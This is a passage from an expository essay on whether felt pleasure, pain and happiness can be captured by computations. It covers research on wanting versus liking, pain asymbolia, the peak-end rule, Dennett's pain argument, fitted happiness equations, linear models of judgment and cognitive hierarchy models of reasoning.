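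A later experiment by Robinson and Berridge is hard to explain with any model that predicts pleasure from a record of past pleasures. Rats learned that a certain lever signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they began to shrink from it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, even though salt had never tasted good to them. Garg's program, which looks up what followed on earlier occasions, would have predicted only unpleasantness and avoided the lever. The rats' brains must have combined the memory of the taste with the body's current state, which is still a calculation but requires an input that Garg's program lacks.

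A model built from choices may therefore be a model of wanting rather than pleasure. If you estimated how much the rats without dopamine enjoyed sugar from how hard they worked for it, you would conclude that they didn't enjoy it at all, but their facial reactions suggest that they did.

### Pain that people don't mind

Pain also has parts that can occur separately. Some patients with brain damage, typically around a fold of the cortex called the insula, can feel a pinprick and correctly say that it hurts and whether it is sharp or dull. But they don't pull away, and some smile. Neurologists call this pain asymbolia. Morphine can have a similar but milder effect. Some patients report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, although the drug often weakens the sensation too.

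Hypnosis has allowed researchers to separate the intensity of pain from its unpleasantness in healthy people. In a 1997 experiment, Rainville and colleagues hypnotized volunteers, had them hold a hand in painfully hot water, and suggested that the pain was either more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness rose and fell with the suggestions, while their ratings of intensity hardly changed.

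A model that lists "pain, strength 7" with a fixed negative weight will therefore be wrong about people with asymbolia. But this is a limited objection to a single scale, because the scale was supposed to measure valence, not the strength of the sensation. A defender can say that asymbolia leaves the strength at 7 and moves the valence to about zero. Strength is then one of several inputs the model uses to compute how much the person minds the pain.

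The philosopher Colin Klein suspects that asymbolia involves more than pain, because the patients also fail to react to other threats. He proposes that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the usual way. If he is right, the model also needs an input for whether a person cares about their body, which is easy to overlook.

### Pain as people remember it

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 men to hold one hand in water at 14 degrees for a minute. In another trial, each man did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 degrees, which is still unpleasant but less so. The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 chose the longer one.

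With invented ratings, suppose that the first minute hurts at 8 and the extra half-minute at 6. There are several ways to turn this into one figure:

| How to combine the ratings | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Add them second by second | 480 | 660 |
| Take the average | 8 | 7.3 |
| Average the worst and the last moment | 8 | 7 |

The long trial is worse only when measured by the sum. The last row is the peak-end rule, which Kahneman and his colleagues proposed to explain how people judge an episode afterwards.

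Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in hospital patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure. Their later ratings of how much pain there had been depended strongly on the worst moment and the last three minutes, and hardly at all on the length of the examination, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. In a later trial of 682 patients (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), doctors left the tube still for up to three minutes at the end of the procedure for half of the patients. This added mild discomfort, but those patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant than the others did, at 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale.

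Duration neglect is well established, but the peak-end rule is less so. Alaybek and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results and found that an experience's length had almost no effect on how people later evaluated it, and that the peak-end rule predicted those evaluations about as well as a plain average of all the moments did.

If remembered pain is the quantity to compute, then adding up the pain of each moment gives the wrong answer. The men's choice also violates the first two conditions for such addition, which together imply that an extra half-minute of mild pain can't improve a trial. Kahneman offers the sum as a standard, not a description, and would reply that the men chose badly because they relied on memory. But if so, choices and memories can't be used as evidence for the sum, which leaves only what people report at the time.

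None of this makes felt value harder to compute. A mind that follows the peak-end rule has to store just two numbers, the worst value so far and the latest one, which is less work than tracking a running total and the elapsed time.

### What a single "like" leaves out

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, disliked questions such as whether he had enjoyed a year abroad. In *Wanting and Liking*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he writes that no situation is completely satisfactory or disagreeable. He thought of the mind as many simple processes, which he called agents. In his view, when you enjoy something, some agents register success while others fail to reach their goals, and "like" is a top-level summary that hides these differences.

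Minsky also argues that we need a summary in order to act. You have to say yes or no to a dessert, and you could rarely decide if your feelings stayed mixed at the summary level. The lower-level processes need more detail because each has to track progress toward its own goal. On this view, strong liking partly measures how thoroughly the mind has suppressed the alternatives, so Minsky advises some suspicion when we like something very much.

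There is evidence that feelings can stay mixed even when people report them. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) asked people separately whether they felt happy and whether they felt sad, before and after a showing of *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy set partly in a concentration camp. Before the film, 10 per cent said they felt both. Afterwards, 44 per cent did. On a single scale from sad to happy, people who felt both would have had to mark a point near the middle, as would people who felt little of either.

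A model can still predict a summary, just as we can easily compute the average of a set of exam marks even though many other sets have the same average. But if Minsky is right, a model that returns only the summary can't predict what happens next. Two evenings may both come to +1, one because everything was mildly pleasant and the other because the food was superb but you felt awful about your friend. You would telephone your friend the next day only after the second evening. The summary would also be no use as an input to further assessments, which is how the list account uses it.

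### Dennett's pain program

The problem so far has been that several quantities are called pleasure or pain. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, Daniel Dennett (1978) argues that for pain, the problem is in the concept itself. He imagines trying to prove a sceptic wrong by writing a pain program, reasoning that most old arguments about what computers can't do had failed on details.

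The sceptic's first objection is that a simulation of pain would not hurt, just as a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. Dennett accepts the point about hurricanes. The objection doesn't affect the two more modest meanings of "reduce to a computation", since a simulation can predict rainfall without producing it. It matters for the third, the claim that having the feeling *is* carrying out the computation.

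To meet the complaint, Dennett replaces the simulation with an imaginary robot that can suffer actual damage, and gradually adds what physiologists knew about pain: fast nerve fibres for the first sharp pang, slow ones for the ache that follows, and older parts of the brain that produce the aversion. The added details make the problem worse. He asks, for instance, how we know that general anaesthetics abolish pain, when a drug that paralysed patients and another that erased their memory would leave them looking just as peaceful. In the 1940s, doctors operated on some patients under curare, which only paralyses, and didn't believe them when they complained afterwards.

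Morphine causes the most trouble, because it sets ordinary beliefs about pain against each other:

1. If you sincerely believe that you are in pain, then you are in pain.
2. Pain is awful by its nature, so nobody can be in pain and not mind it.
3. Some patients on morphine sincerely believe that they are in pain and don't mind it.

Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all of them. A program that counts the morphine patient as being in pain violates the second belief, and a program that doesn't violates the first. Better programming can't resolve this conflict, and Dennett concludes that the problem is our concept of pain, not the computer. He would drop the idea that pain has essential features and let brain scientists find out which states normally produce its normal effects.

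Dennett may overstate the contradiction. Someone could hold the second belief as a rule about typical pains, with morphine as an exception. The surveys also suggest that people have no fixed theory of pain to refute. But his argument still raises a problem for the third meaning of "reduce". Before anyone can say whether pain is a computation, they have to decide which of the ordinary beliefs to keep, and the word "pain" will refer to different states depending on what they decide. The word is therefore too imprecise to identify what should be reduced, though this is no evidence that feelings are irreducible.

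Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, think this can be repaired. The philosopher David Lewis held that "pain" refers to whatever state is typically caused by damage and typically makes people wince, complain and try to stop it. The state need not play this whole role every time, so the patient on morphine can be in pain without minding. Campero finds four parts of the role that recur in the literature: valenced experiences motivate us directly, they can be traded off against one another, they make us want the experience itself to end, and they feel like our own. Wanting the experience itself to end explains why people take painkillers, which don't treat the injury.

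Functionalists can also answer the objection that a simulated hurricane gets nothing wet. Wetness requires water, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether pain is more like wetness or addition, so the comparison can't settle the question. Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, argues against functionalism by developing Hilary Putnam's version of the worry that even a wall carries out every computation. If it does, and computation is enough for pain, then walls must feel pain too. McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, defends the computational view but expects that it will always sound like explaining pain away. He thinks it can prevail only if the evidence outweighs intuition, and admits that he can't supply such evidence.

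### Choosing a measure

Researchers can test a model of how good or bad things feel before that argument is settled, but they have to say which measurement the model should match.

Asking people how they feel at the time is the best way to measure felt valence, because it is the only direct way. Their answers are coarse, and depend on how many scales the researcher offers. Reports made afterwards measure memory. Choices have real consequences and can reveal reactions that people don't report, but they also depend on what people want, what they remember and what else is on offer. Bodily responses are useful when people can't or won't say how they feel. For example, Winkielman and colleagues cite recordings of face muscles in which people frowned more at neutral symbols after hidden angry faces than after hidden happy ones. But we treat a frown as a sign of displeasure only because people who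 frown have so often said they were displeased.

Two measures can disagree even if there is only one quantity. Suppose all the measures depend only on one hidden number, and none of them ever falls when that number rises. A less sensitive measure can then stay still while another moves, which may be all that happened with the soft drink. But two such measures can't put the same two situations in opposite orders.

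Lip-licking and effort appear to rank the rats in opposite orders. A rat without dopamine that tastes strong sugar should lick its lips more than a normal rat that tastes weak sugar, but only the normal rat will cross the cage for the sugar. In the cold-water experiment, the short trial has less total pain when each moment is added up, but most of the men chose the long one. In either case, no single number can underlie both measures, however it is rescaled.

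The list account can still hold if it drops the single total. A program can return a rating for the moment, a strength of wanting and a remembered value as easily as one number, and researchers can check each against its own measure. Since the account is about how situations feel, it should mainly predict what people report at the time. For subconscious affect, it has to predict behaviour or bodily responses instead, and a model that predicts mood perfectly could still be wrong about how much people will drink. Combining the results into one figure for the evening also requires a rule for weighting them, which the experiments don't provide.

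## How well short formulas predict what people feel

Nobody seems to have tested the list account as a whole. The closest thing to a test concerns momentary happiness, which is how happy people say they are right now when asked during a task. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, proposed an equation that gives each of a few named facts a weight and adds them up. They fitted it to the happiness ratings of 26 people who gambled for small sums in a brain scanner.

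Each person started with £20 and made 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, they rated their happiness by moving a cursor along a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy". The researchers converted the cursor's position to a score from 0 to 100.

The equation uses three quantities. The certain reward (CR) is the sure amount, if the person took it. The expected value (EV) is the average of the gamble's two results, if they gambled. The reward prediction error (RPE) is the result minus the expected value. A gamble on £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1, so winning gives an error of +£1 and losing gives −£1. The predicted rating after trial *t* is

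Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + *w*₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + *w*₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ,

where each sum runs over all the trials *j* so far. The constant *w*₀ is the person's baseline, and the other weights say how much a pound of each kind counts. The fading factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older trials count for less.

### One rating by hand

Suppose someone has a baseline of 50 and weights of 8 for certain rewards, 5 for expected values and 10 for prediction errors. These numbers are invented. With a fading factor of 0.67, an event five trials back counts 0.67⁵, or about 0.135, of what it counted when it happened. Over the last six trials, this person took a sure £0 twice, which adds nothing, and did four other things:

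| Trials back | What happened | Effect at the time | Share left | Effect now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gambled on £2 or £0 and won £2 | 5 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 15 | 0.135 | +2.0 |
| 3 | Took a sure 50p | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 0.301 | +1.2 |
| 1 | Gambled on +£1 or −£1 and lost £1 | 5 × 0 − 10 × 1 = −10 | 0.67 | −6.7 |
| 0 | Gambled on £1.20 or £0 and won £1.20 | 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.6 = 9 | 1 | +9.0 |

The effects add up to 5.5, so the equation predicts a rating of 55.5. If the same four things had happened in the opposite order, it would predict about 66, although the person would have earned the same £2.70.

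The sums can be calculated without a record of every trial. Because the effects of past trials all fade at the same rate, you can multiply the last distance from the baseline by 0.67 and add the effect of the newest trial. Just before the final win, this person was 5.2 points below baseline. Two-thirds of that is about −3.5, and adding 9 gives 5.5 again. A mind that worked this way would need to store only one number between trials, and each update would take the same few steps no matter how many trials came before.

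The formula counts a gamble's expected value (EV) twice, once on its own and once, negatively, in the prediction error. With the weights above, a gamble contributes 5 × EV + 10 × (result − EV) to happiness, which simplifies to 10 × result − 5 × EV. A higher expected value therefore makes the person happier before the result is known, but makes any given result feel worse afterwards. A result of £0 lowers happiness by 5 points if the alternative was to win £2, and raises it by 5 points if the alternative was to lose £2.

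Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could tell passengers there is a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay, and then announce that the delay will be one hour. If the only other possibility was a one-hour delay, the expected value is −3.5 hours and the prediction error is +2.5. If each hour of delay counts as a loss of one pound, the invented weights give 5 × (−3.5) + 10 × 2.5 = +7.5, so the formula predicts that the passengers end up happier than if nothing had happened. The result is positive whenever the weight on errors is more than 1.4 times the weight on expectations. They warn that the airline might regret mentioning six hours.

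### How good the fit is

On average, the equation accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings (r² = 0.47), though this differed considerably between people. It used three weights, a baseline and a fading factor that averaged 0.61.

Earnings alone predicted happiness much less well. People ended the experiment with significantly more money than they started with, but no happier, and how much they earned did not reliably predict how their happiness had changed. The equation explains this because a steady income soon becomes expected, and a pound won ten trials ago has almost no effect.

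The researchers then ran two more laboratory experiments, partly with the same people. In one, the screen always showed the participants' total earnings, in case they had been unhappy only because they had lost track of them. The pattern of weights was the same. In the other, half of the gambles ended with a message that the outcome had been added to the total, without saying what it was. Even when people never learned the result, a good gamble made them happier. In this experiment, the equation had a median r² of 0.43, against 0.39 for a version that replaced the prediction error with the amount won. So expectations matter, but a simpler formula that doesn't compare the outcome with what was expected fits almost as well.

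In a much larger test, 18,420 unpaid players of a phone game each made 30 choices and rated their happiness 12 times. The researchers divided the players into 92 groups. All three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expectations in all but one. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used only the first rating each player made after starting to choose, before anyone could have developed a habit of answering in a certain way.

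An independent team, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), later repeated the laboratory experiment in a preregistered study, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, and mostly confirmed the original results. They found no links between the formula's weights for each person and that person's personality traits.

How well the equations fit varies more than the pattern of their weights does. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, a version based only on the history of rewards in a different task had a mean r² of 0.26. The fit was much better in the newest large study, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which added a term for a steady drift in mood over the session. Mean r² was 0.67 for 44 people in a laboratory, 0.69 and 0.64 for two online groups of 747 and 235, and 0.47 for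 116 patients with affective disorders. Such equations left more than half of the variation unexplained in the original experiment, but this is not a general rule.

All these figures come from fitting the weights to each person's own ratings, which makes the equation look more accurate. Fixing the weights beforehand is a stricter test. When Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in the other three, the median r² was only somewhat above 0.23. The form of the equation seems to carry over from one setting to another much better than the weights do.

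Some differences between people are stable, and some are associated with their mental health. Wang and colleagues separated depression-specific traits from those that depression shares with anxiety. People with more depression-specific traits reacted less to prediction errors, both among patients and among everyone else. People with more anxiety-specific traits reacted more strongly, but the researchers detected this only when they pooled the groups without a diagnosis, and not in the patients. These links are weak. Among the patients, depression scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in how strongly people reacted to errors, so you could not use a questionnaire to set someone's weights.

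Brain scans also provide some evidence that the brain computes something like this equation. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives a lot of dopamine, followed the same three quantities as the ratings. However, a test of whether the gambles affected happiness through this activity was not significant, so the evidence that the equation describes how the brain produces the ratings is much weaker than the evidence that it predicts them.

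### Winning or the size of the prize

In those gambles, a bigger win always meant both more money and a bigger surprise. Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the two in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Seventy-five people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car was worth if it won, and the computer set these amounts at random. People weren't told each car's chance of winning, so they had to learn it from the races. In one version, the better car won 80 per cent of the time throughout. In the other, the cars swapped their chances of winning every 20 races.

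Two prediction errors are possible here, a probability error and a reward error. If you think your car has a 70 per cent chance of winning and it wins, the probability error is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, whether the prize was 10 points or 50. If it loses, the probability error is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The reward error also depends on the size of the prize. Only the probability error is useful for learning which car is better.

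People used both the odds and the prizes when they chose a car, but the size of the prize hardly affected their happiness after the race. An equation with the estimated chance of winning and the probability error had a mean r² of 0.58 in the steady version of the task and 0.62 in the changing one. The corresponding equation with expected rewards and reward errors, which is much closer to the 2014 original, had 0.43 and 0.48. Modelling people's happiness from their choices would therefore overstate how much the size of the prize affected it.

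Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness reflects what people learn. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that prize size mattered little, because people may simply have been pleased when their car won. A tally of recent wins and losses, with no estimate of the odds, scored 0.57 and 0.63. That was almost as good a fit as their own equation, which had a modest advantage in the steady version and none in the changing one.

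Either way, this makes it harder to write one list of what affects happiness that works for every task. The size of a win matters when people choose between gambles with known odds, but apparently not when they have to learn the odds of a race. Blain and Rutledge expect prize size to matter again in a task where people have to keep track of changing prizes. If they are right, a general formula would need a rule for identifying what a person is trying to learn, because that would determine which inputs to include. Happiness also didn't simply track learning. People revised their estimates about three times as fast when the cars' odds kept swapping, but their happiness faded at nearly the same rate in both versions of the task.

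### Other people's winnings

The work described so far does not include friends. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) added them in a limited way. Forty-seven people met in groups of four and then went to separate rooms. On some trials, they made their own choices as before. On others, they watched what they believed were a partner's earlier choices, and both people received the consequences. If the partner had gambled, each person got an independent result, so one could win while the other lost.

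The researchers extended the equation with two terms. If *R* is your own reward and *O* is the other person's, the additions are

*w*₄ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ max(*R*ⱼ − *O*ⱼ, 0) + *w*₅ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ max(*O*ⱼ − *R*ⱼ, 0).

The expression max(*x*, 0) equals *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise, so the first term counts only when you have more, and the second only when you have less. Rutledge and colleagues call these terms guilt and envy. On average, both weights were negative, so people were less happy with an unequal result even when they had come out ahead. People who minded having less were no more likely than others to mind having more.

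Adding the two terms raised the mean r² from 0.39 to 0.44, and the improvement remained after a penalty for the extra weights. Still, about 90 per cent of what the equation explained had nothing to do with the partner. It may be surprising that the partner had any effect, since the partner was a stranger in another room.

The best reason to take the social weights seriously is that they were related to how much money people gave away in a different task. Before the gambles with a partner, participants had divided £2 or £3 between themselves and that person, who would never learn how much they gave. Those who were later happier when the partner won than when the partner lost had given away 30 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the others. This link between happiness ratings and behaviour with real money would be hard to explain if participants were only giving the ratings they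 thought the experimenter wanted.

Participants took 1.7 seconds on average to make a rating, and each rating depended on the last five to ten events. Rutledge and colleagues argue that this is too quick for deliberate calculation, and surely nobody was working out the sums in the table above. But if mood works like the running total, the calculation happened earlier, a little at a time, and the person only had to consult the result. So the speed does not show that people did a complicated unconscious calculation during those 1.7 seconds.

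"Guilt" is a loose name for the first social term, since the participants had no influence on what the partner got. Gädeke and colleagues, whose restaurant example we have been using, let participants choose for both people on some trials. On others, the partner appeared to choose. Participants had first spent about 15 minutes playing a blindfold drawing game with the partner, so that they would care a little about the partner.

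The equation for this experiment replaces the inequality terms with the partner's prediction errors, separating those that followed the participant's own choices from those that followed the partner's. The first study had 40 participants and the second had 44. The table gives the mean r² and the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) for five versions of the equation. BIC falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra weight, so a lower value is better, and −1,000 is better than −785.

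| Terms added to the basic equation | r², study 1 | BIC, study 1 | r², study 2 | BIC, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | −1,000 | 0.374 | −693 |
| Size of the inequality | 0.346 | −916 | 0.394 | −620 |
| Guilt and envy | 0.354 | −785 | 0.405 | −491 |
| Partner's errors, by who chose | 0.370 | −866 | 0.433 | −616 |
| Partner's errors after own choices only | 0.361 | −999 | 0.422 | −735 |

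In the first study, the equation that leaves out the partner comes first by a single point, effectively a tie. In the second, the version in the last row is clearly best. That version also comes first in both studies under a different criterion with a milder penalty. The guilt and envy terms, which had won in 2016, do worse than the basic equation on both criteria in both studies. The two studies therefore support the idea that a partner's results affect happiness, but give little support to those particular social terms.

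Participants' extra unhappiness when their own choice had gone badly for the partner does not depend on these comparisons, and it appeared in both studies whether the participant's own result was good or bad. When the partner got the better result, who had chosen made no difference to participants' happiness. People blamed themselves for bad results without taking credit for good ones, which the equation cannot express because it gives a partner's pleasant and unpleasant surprises the same weight.

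The factors "I chose" and "it went badly for my friend" interact, like the pineapple and the sun-dried tomatoes. Gädeke and colleagues found this interaction because they designed an experiment to look for it, and a dinner has many more pairs of factors that could interact.

Neither the study by Gädeke and colleagues nor the 2016 study tested recursive combination. In both, a computer secretly made the partner's choices. Gädeke and colleagues regret the deception but point out that it prevented two people's decisions and results from influencing each other in complex ways. The social terms also include the partner's money but not the partner's mood, so they don't represent your friend noticing that you look miserable. None of this work tests whether two people's feelings settle down in the way the simultaneous equations predict.

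### Expectation and pain

Pain has a short formula of its own, in which expectation works in the opposite direction. Several neuroscientists, including Christian Büchel, have proposed that the brain treats pain as an estimate. It combines the signal from the body with what the person expects, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable:

Felt pain = *e* + *k*(*s* − *e*), with *k* = σₑ² / (σₑ² + σₛ²).

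Here *s* is the strength of the signal, *e* is the expected strength, and σₛ and σₑ are their uncertainties. If the uncertainties follow bell curves, this is the best possible estimate from the two. Suppose the signal from a hot plate is 70, with an uncertainty of 10, and you expect 40 because you have taken a pill. If you are unsure about the pill (σₑ = 20), *k* is 0.8 and you feel 64. If you trust it as much as the signal (σₑ = 10), you feel 55. If you are very confident in it (σₑ = 5), *k* falls to 0.2 and you feel 46.

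In a 2011 experiment, Ulrike Bingel and colleagues showed that expectation can change how well a painkiller works. They applied painful heat to 22 volunteers, who rated the pain at 66 out of 100 on average. A strong painkiller given without their knowledge brought the rating down to 55. It fell to 39 when the experimenters said that the drug was starting, then rose to 64 when they said that it had stopped, although the drug was still flowing at the same dose.

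These numbers fit the formula, but so would many others. Because the heat and the dose were the same, the 25 points between 39 and 64 should equal (1 − *k*) times the change in what people expected. If *k* was 0.5, their expectations must have moved by 50 points, and if it was 0.2, by about 31. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that expectation changes pain, but it provides little evidence about whether reliability sets the weight. Testing that would require changing how sure people are without changing what they expect.

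Both formulas use the difference between what the person got and what they expected. But expecting something good makes a given result feel worse in the gambling task, while expecting relief makes the same heat feel better in the pain experiment. This may be because a number on a screen is unambiguous. If σₛ is zero, *k* is 1 and the expectation can't shift the estimate, so it can only provide a contrast. A burn is more ambiguous than a number, and most of what happens at a restaurant is probably more ambiguous still. Expecting a good meal might make a decent dish taste better or make it disappointing. Neither formula contains the rule that a list with the entry "expected a good meal" would need to tell which.

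### What the experimenters supplied

The happiness equation lends support to the list account. The researchers estimated the rule from the gamblers' ratings, without asking them how their feelings worked, and it was short, roughly repeatable and easy to compute. At least in this part of emotional life, neither tacit judgement nor a combinatorial explosion kept them from finding a useful rule.

The prizes in the 2014 laboratory experiment went up to only £3. These were enough to move successive ratings by about 17 points, but we can't tell from them whether the same equation applies to a divorce or a funeral. Another limit is that the equation predicts what people say they feel, not the kind of reaction that changed how much the thirsty students drank.

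It also isn't clear what accounts for the unexplained part of the ratings. Some of it must be noise, since nobody can rate their own happiness to the nearest point on a hundred-point scale. The rest may come from facts that the equation leaves out, such as boredom, an itch or a memory of last week, or from facts that it combines in the wrong way. A critic who believes in tacit judgement therefore can't simply attribute the unexplained part to it. To separate the noise from the rest, researchers would need to know how closely a person's ratings agree when the same events happen twice, but events never repeat exactly.

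The equation's biggest advantage was that the experimenters had already chosen its inputs. Each trial showed a few amounts, all in one currency and with known odds in most versions, and left out almost everything else. Participants did not have to work out that a song mattered because of a wedding. To apply the same equation to the dinner, someone would first have to decide how many pounds your friend's disappointment is worth and how much better you expected the fish to be.

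## How many factors and levels of other minds people use

The happiness equation is a weighted sum, and psychologists used weighted sums to imitate human judgement long before anyone fitted one to gamblers' moods. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace on how people judge corn. These studies are relevant to combinatorial explosion because it is a problem for a model of people only if people themselves combine many factors freely or follow one another's thoughts through many levels.

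### Imitating a judge

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, looked at how clinicians turn test results, symptoms and life histories into a verdict on a patient. The paper's abstract describes this as a complex process that differs from one clinician to the next, but one that researchers can still study rigorously. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied the method on a large scale. It has four steps:

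1. Describe every case with the same few numbers. Goldberg had 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores from a personality questionnaire.
2. Get a judge's verdict on every case. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each set of scores from least to most psychotic. Every patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and the psychologists were trying to tell which.
3. Find the 11 weights that bring the weighted sum of the scores as close as possible to one judge's ratings. The real diagnoses play no part in this.
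4. Check how closely the sum follows the ratings.

For the typical psychologist, the correlation between the sum and the ratings was 0.77, so the sum accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation. For the average rating of all 29 psychologists, the correlation was 0.89, so the sum accounted for about 79 per cent. Averaging cancels out much of each person's inconsistency, along with any quirks that the others don't share. Interactions between the scores could explain at most about a fifth of the variation in the average rating, and some of that fifth is probably noise.

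This is a surprisingly good result for a sum, because the psychologist Paul Meehl had picked the task as one where sums should fail. Clinicians believed that the meaning of a high score on one scale depended on the scores on the others.

For 86 per cent of the psychologists, the sum based on their ratings also predicted the real diagnoses better than they did, though the typical gain was small (a correlation of 0.31 instead of 0.28). Goldberg attributes this to people getting tired, bored and distracted, and so judging identical cases differently, while the sum always applies the same weights.

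The psychologists did more than add up scores. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed Meehl's data and found a better fit with models that included the scatter of a patient's scores, meaning how spread out they were. Including scatter goes beyond a plain sum but adds little complexity, because a single measure takes in all 11 scores without needing a separate entry for each combination.

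Dawes has an example that is closer to felt value than diagnosing a stranger from a questionnaire. After a physician asked whether one of these formulas could predict how well he and his wife got along, Dawes tried the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. In one set of 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference had a correlation of 0.40 with how happy they said they were together, although neither rate reliably predicted happiness by itself. In a Texas study of 28 couples, one participant decided to get a divorce after seeing how the count was going. The correlation in that study was 0.81, perhaps because participants rated their happiness after keeping count.

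### What a good fit can hide

None of this shows that a judge's mind adds anything up, because weighted sums can imitate other kinds of rules very well. Hoffman called the weighted sum a "paramorphic" representation. Dawes explains that he meant it simulates the judge's verdicts without describing the process behind them.

Suppose someone's enjoyment of an evening is their rating of the food multiplied by their rating of the company, each on a scale from 1 to 5. This rule is pure interaction, so an extra point for the food adds five points of enjoyment in the best company and only one in the worst. The closest weighted sum is 3 × food + 3 × company − 9.

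| Food | Company | True value (product) | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Over all 25 combinations, the sum of the factors accounts for 90 per cent of the variation, so a researcher with slightly noisy ratings could easily conclude that the person adds them.

Dawes reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters set the values with the formula *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, in which every term is a product of two features, but adding the three features with equal weights still gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. The participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.84.

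Sums do this well when more of any factor never makes things worse, whatever the other factors are. They fail when one factor reverses the effect of another, as with the pineapple and the sun-dried tomatoes. If a salad scores 9 with either ingredient alone, −10 with both and 0 with neither, the closest sum accounts for only 20 per cent of the variation in scores, and it ranks the salad with neither ingredient as the best of the four.

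The close fits count against only one kind of complexity, in which verdicts depend heavily on many scores reversing one another's effects. No sum could have followed such verdicts so closely. The clinicians may still have multiplied scores, used thresholds, or done something nobody has thought of. This hardly matters for predicting a verdict, but someone who wants to reproduce the process, including its intermediate results and mistakes, learns rather little from the 11 weights.

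Social feelings may also contain more reversals than questionnaire scores do. A friend's compliment is pleasant unless the friend is being sarcastic, in which case a warmer compliment is worse.

### How many steps ahead people think

Economists have used a guessing game to measure how deeply people reason about one another. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If everyone else chose 100, the best guess would be 67. But if the others work that out too, none of them will go above 67, so the best guess is no more than 45, and so on down. If all the players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too, they will all choose 0. In experiments, the average is typically between 20 and 35.

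Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explain this by assuming that people stop after a few steps of reasoning. Step-0 players choose at random, so their choices average 50. Step-1 players assume that everyone else is at step 0. Step-2 players assume that everyone else is at step 0 or 1, and players at each higher step likewise assume a mixture of all the steps below their own. The shares of players at each step follow a Poisson distribution, which is determined by the average number of steps.

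Here is a round in a large group with an average of 1.5 steps:

| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Their guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 34.3 | 22.8 |

The step-2 players expect an average of 40 because they think two-fifths of the others guess 50 on average and three-fifths guess 33.3. The whole group's guesses average about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3, and a perfect logician who guesses 0 loses to somebody who has thought four steps ahead.

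Each of 24 groups who played versions of this game had an estimated average number of steps. These estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median, but it is the mean of the individual estimates.) In 60 other games of several kinds, the median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between about 1 and 2.2.

The figure varies with the players and the size of the prize. The estimate was 1.0 for company chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for professional portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version, quadrupling the prize at least doubled the estimate. People can evidently think further ahead when they have the training or a reason to bother, so 1.5 describes their usual behavior rather than their limit.

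A player's number of steps is also inferred from a model. Someone who could reason through ten steps but expects everyone else to guess at random will guess 33 and count as a step-1 player. The model failed badly in three games where people often chose the perfectly rational option even though no number of steps leads to it. *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) checked more directly what the model assumes about players' beliefs, by asking some people to predict how others had played. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who would exploit them, which is roughly the mixture the model assumes.

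If people stop after one or two steps, there are few chains of thoughts about thoughts. Players in the model treat the others as a crowd instead of following each chain separately, so each further step requires one more average, and a step-3 player calculates three. You can't group your friends together as freely at a dinner, because it matters which of them is upset.

### Following a story about beliefs

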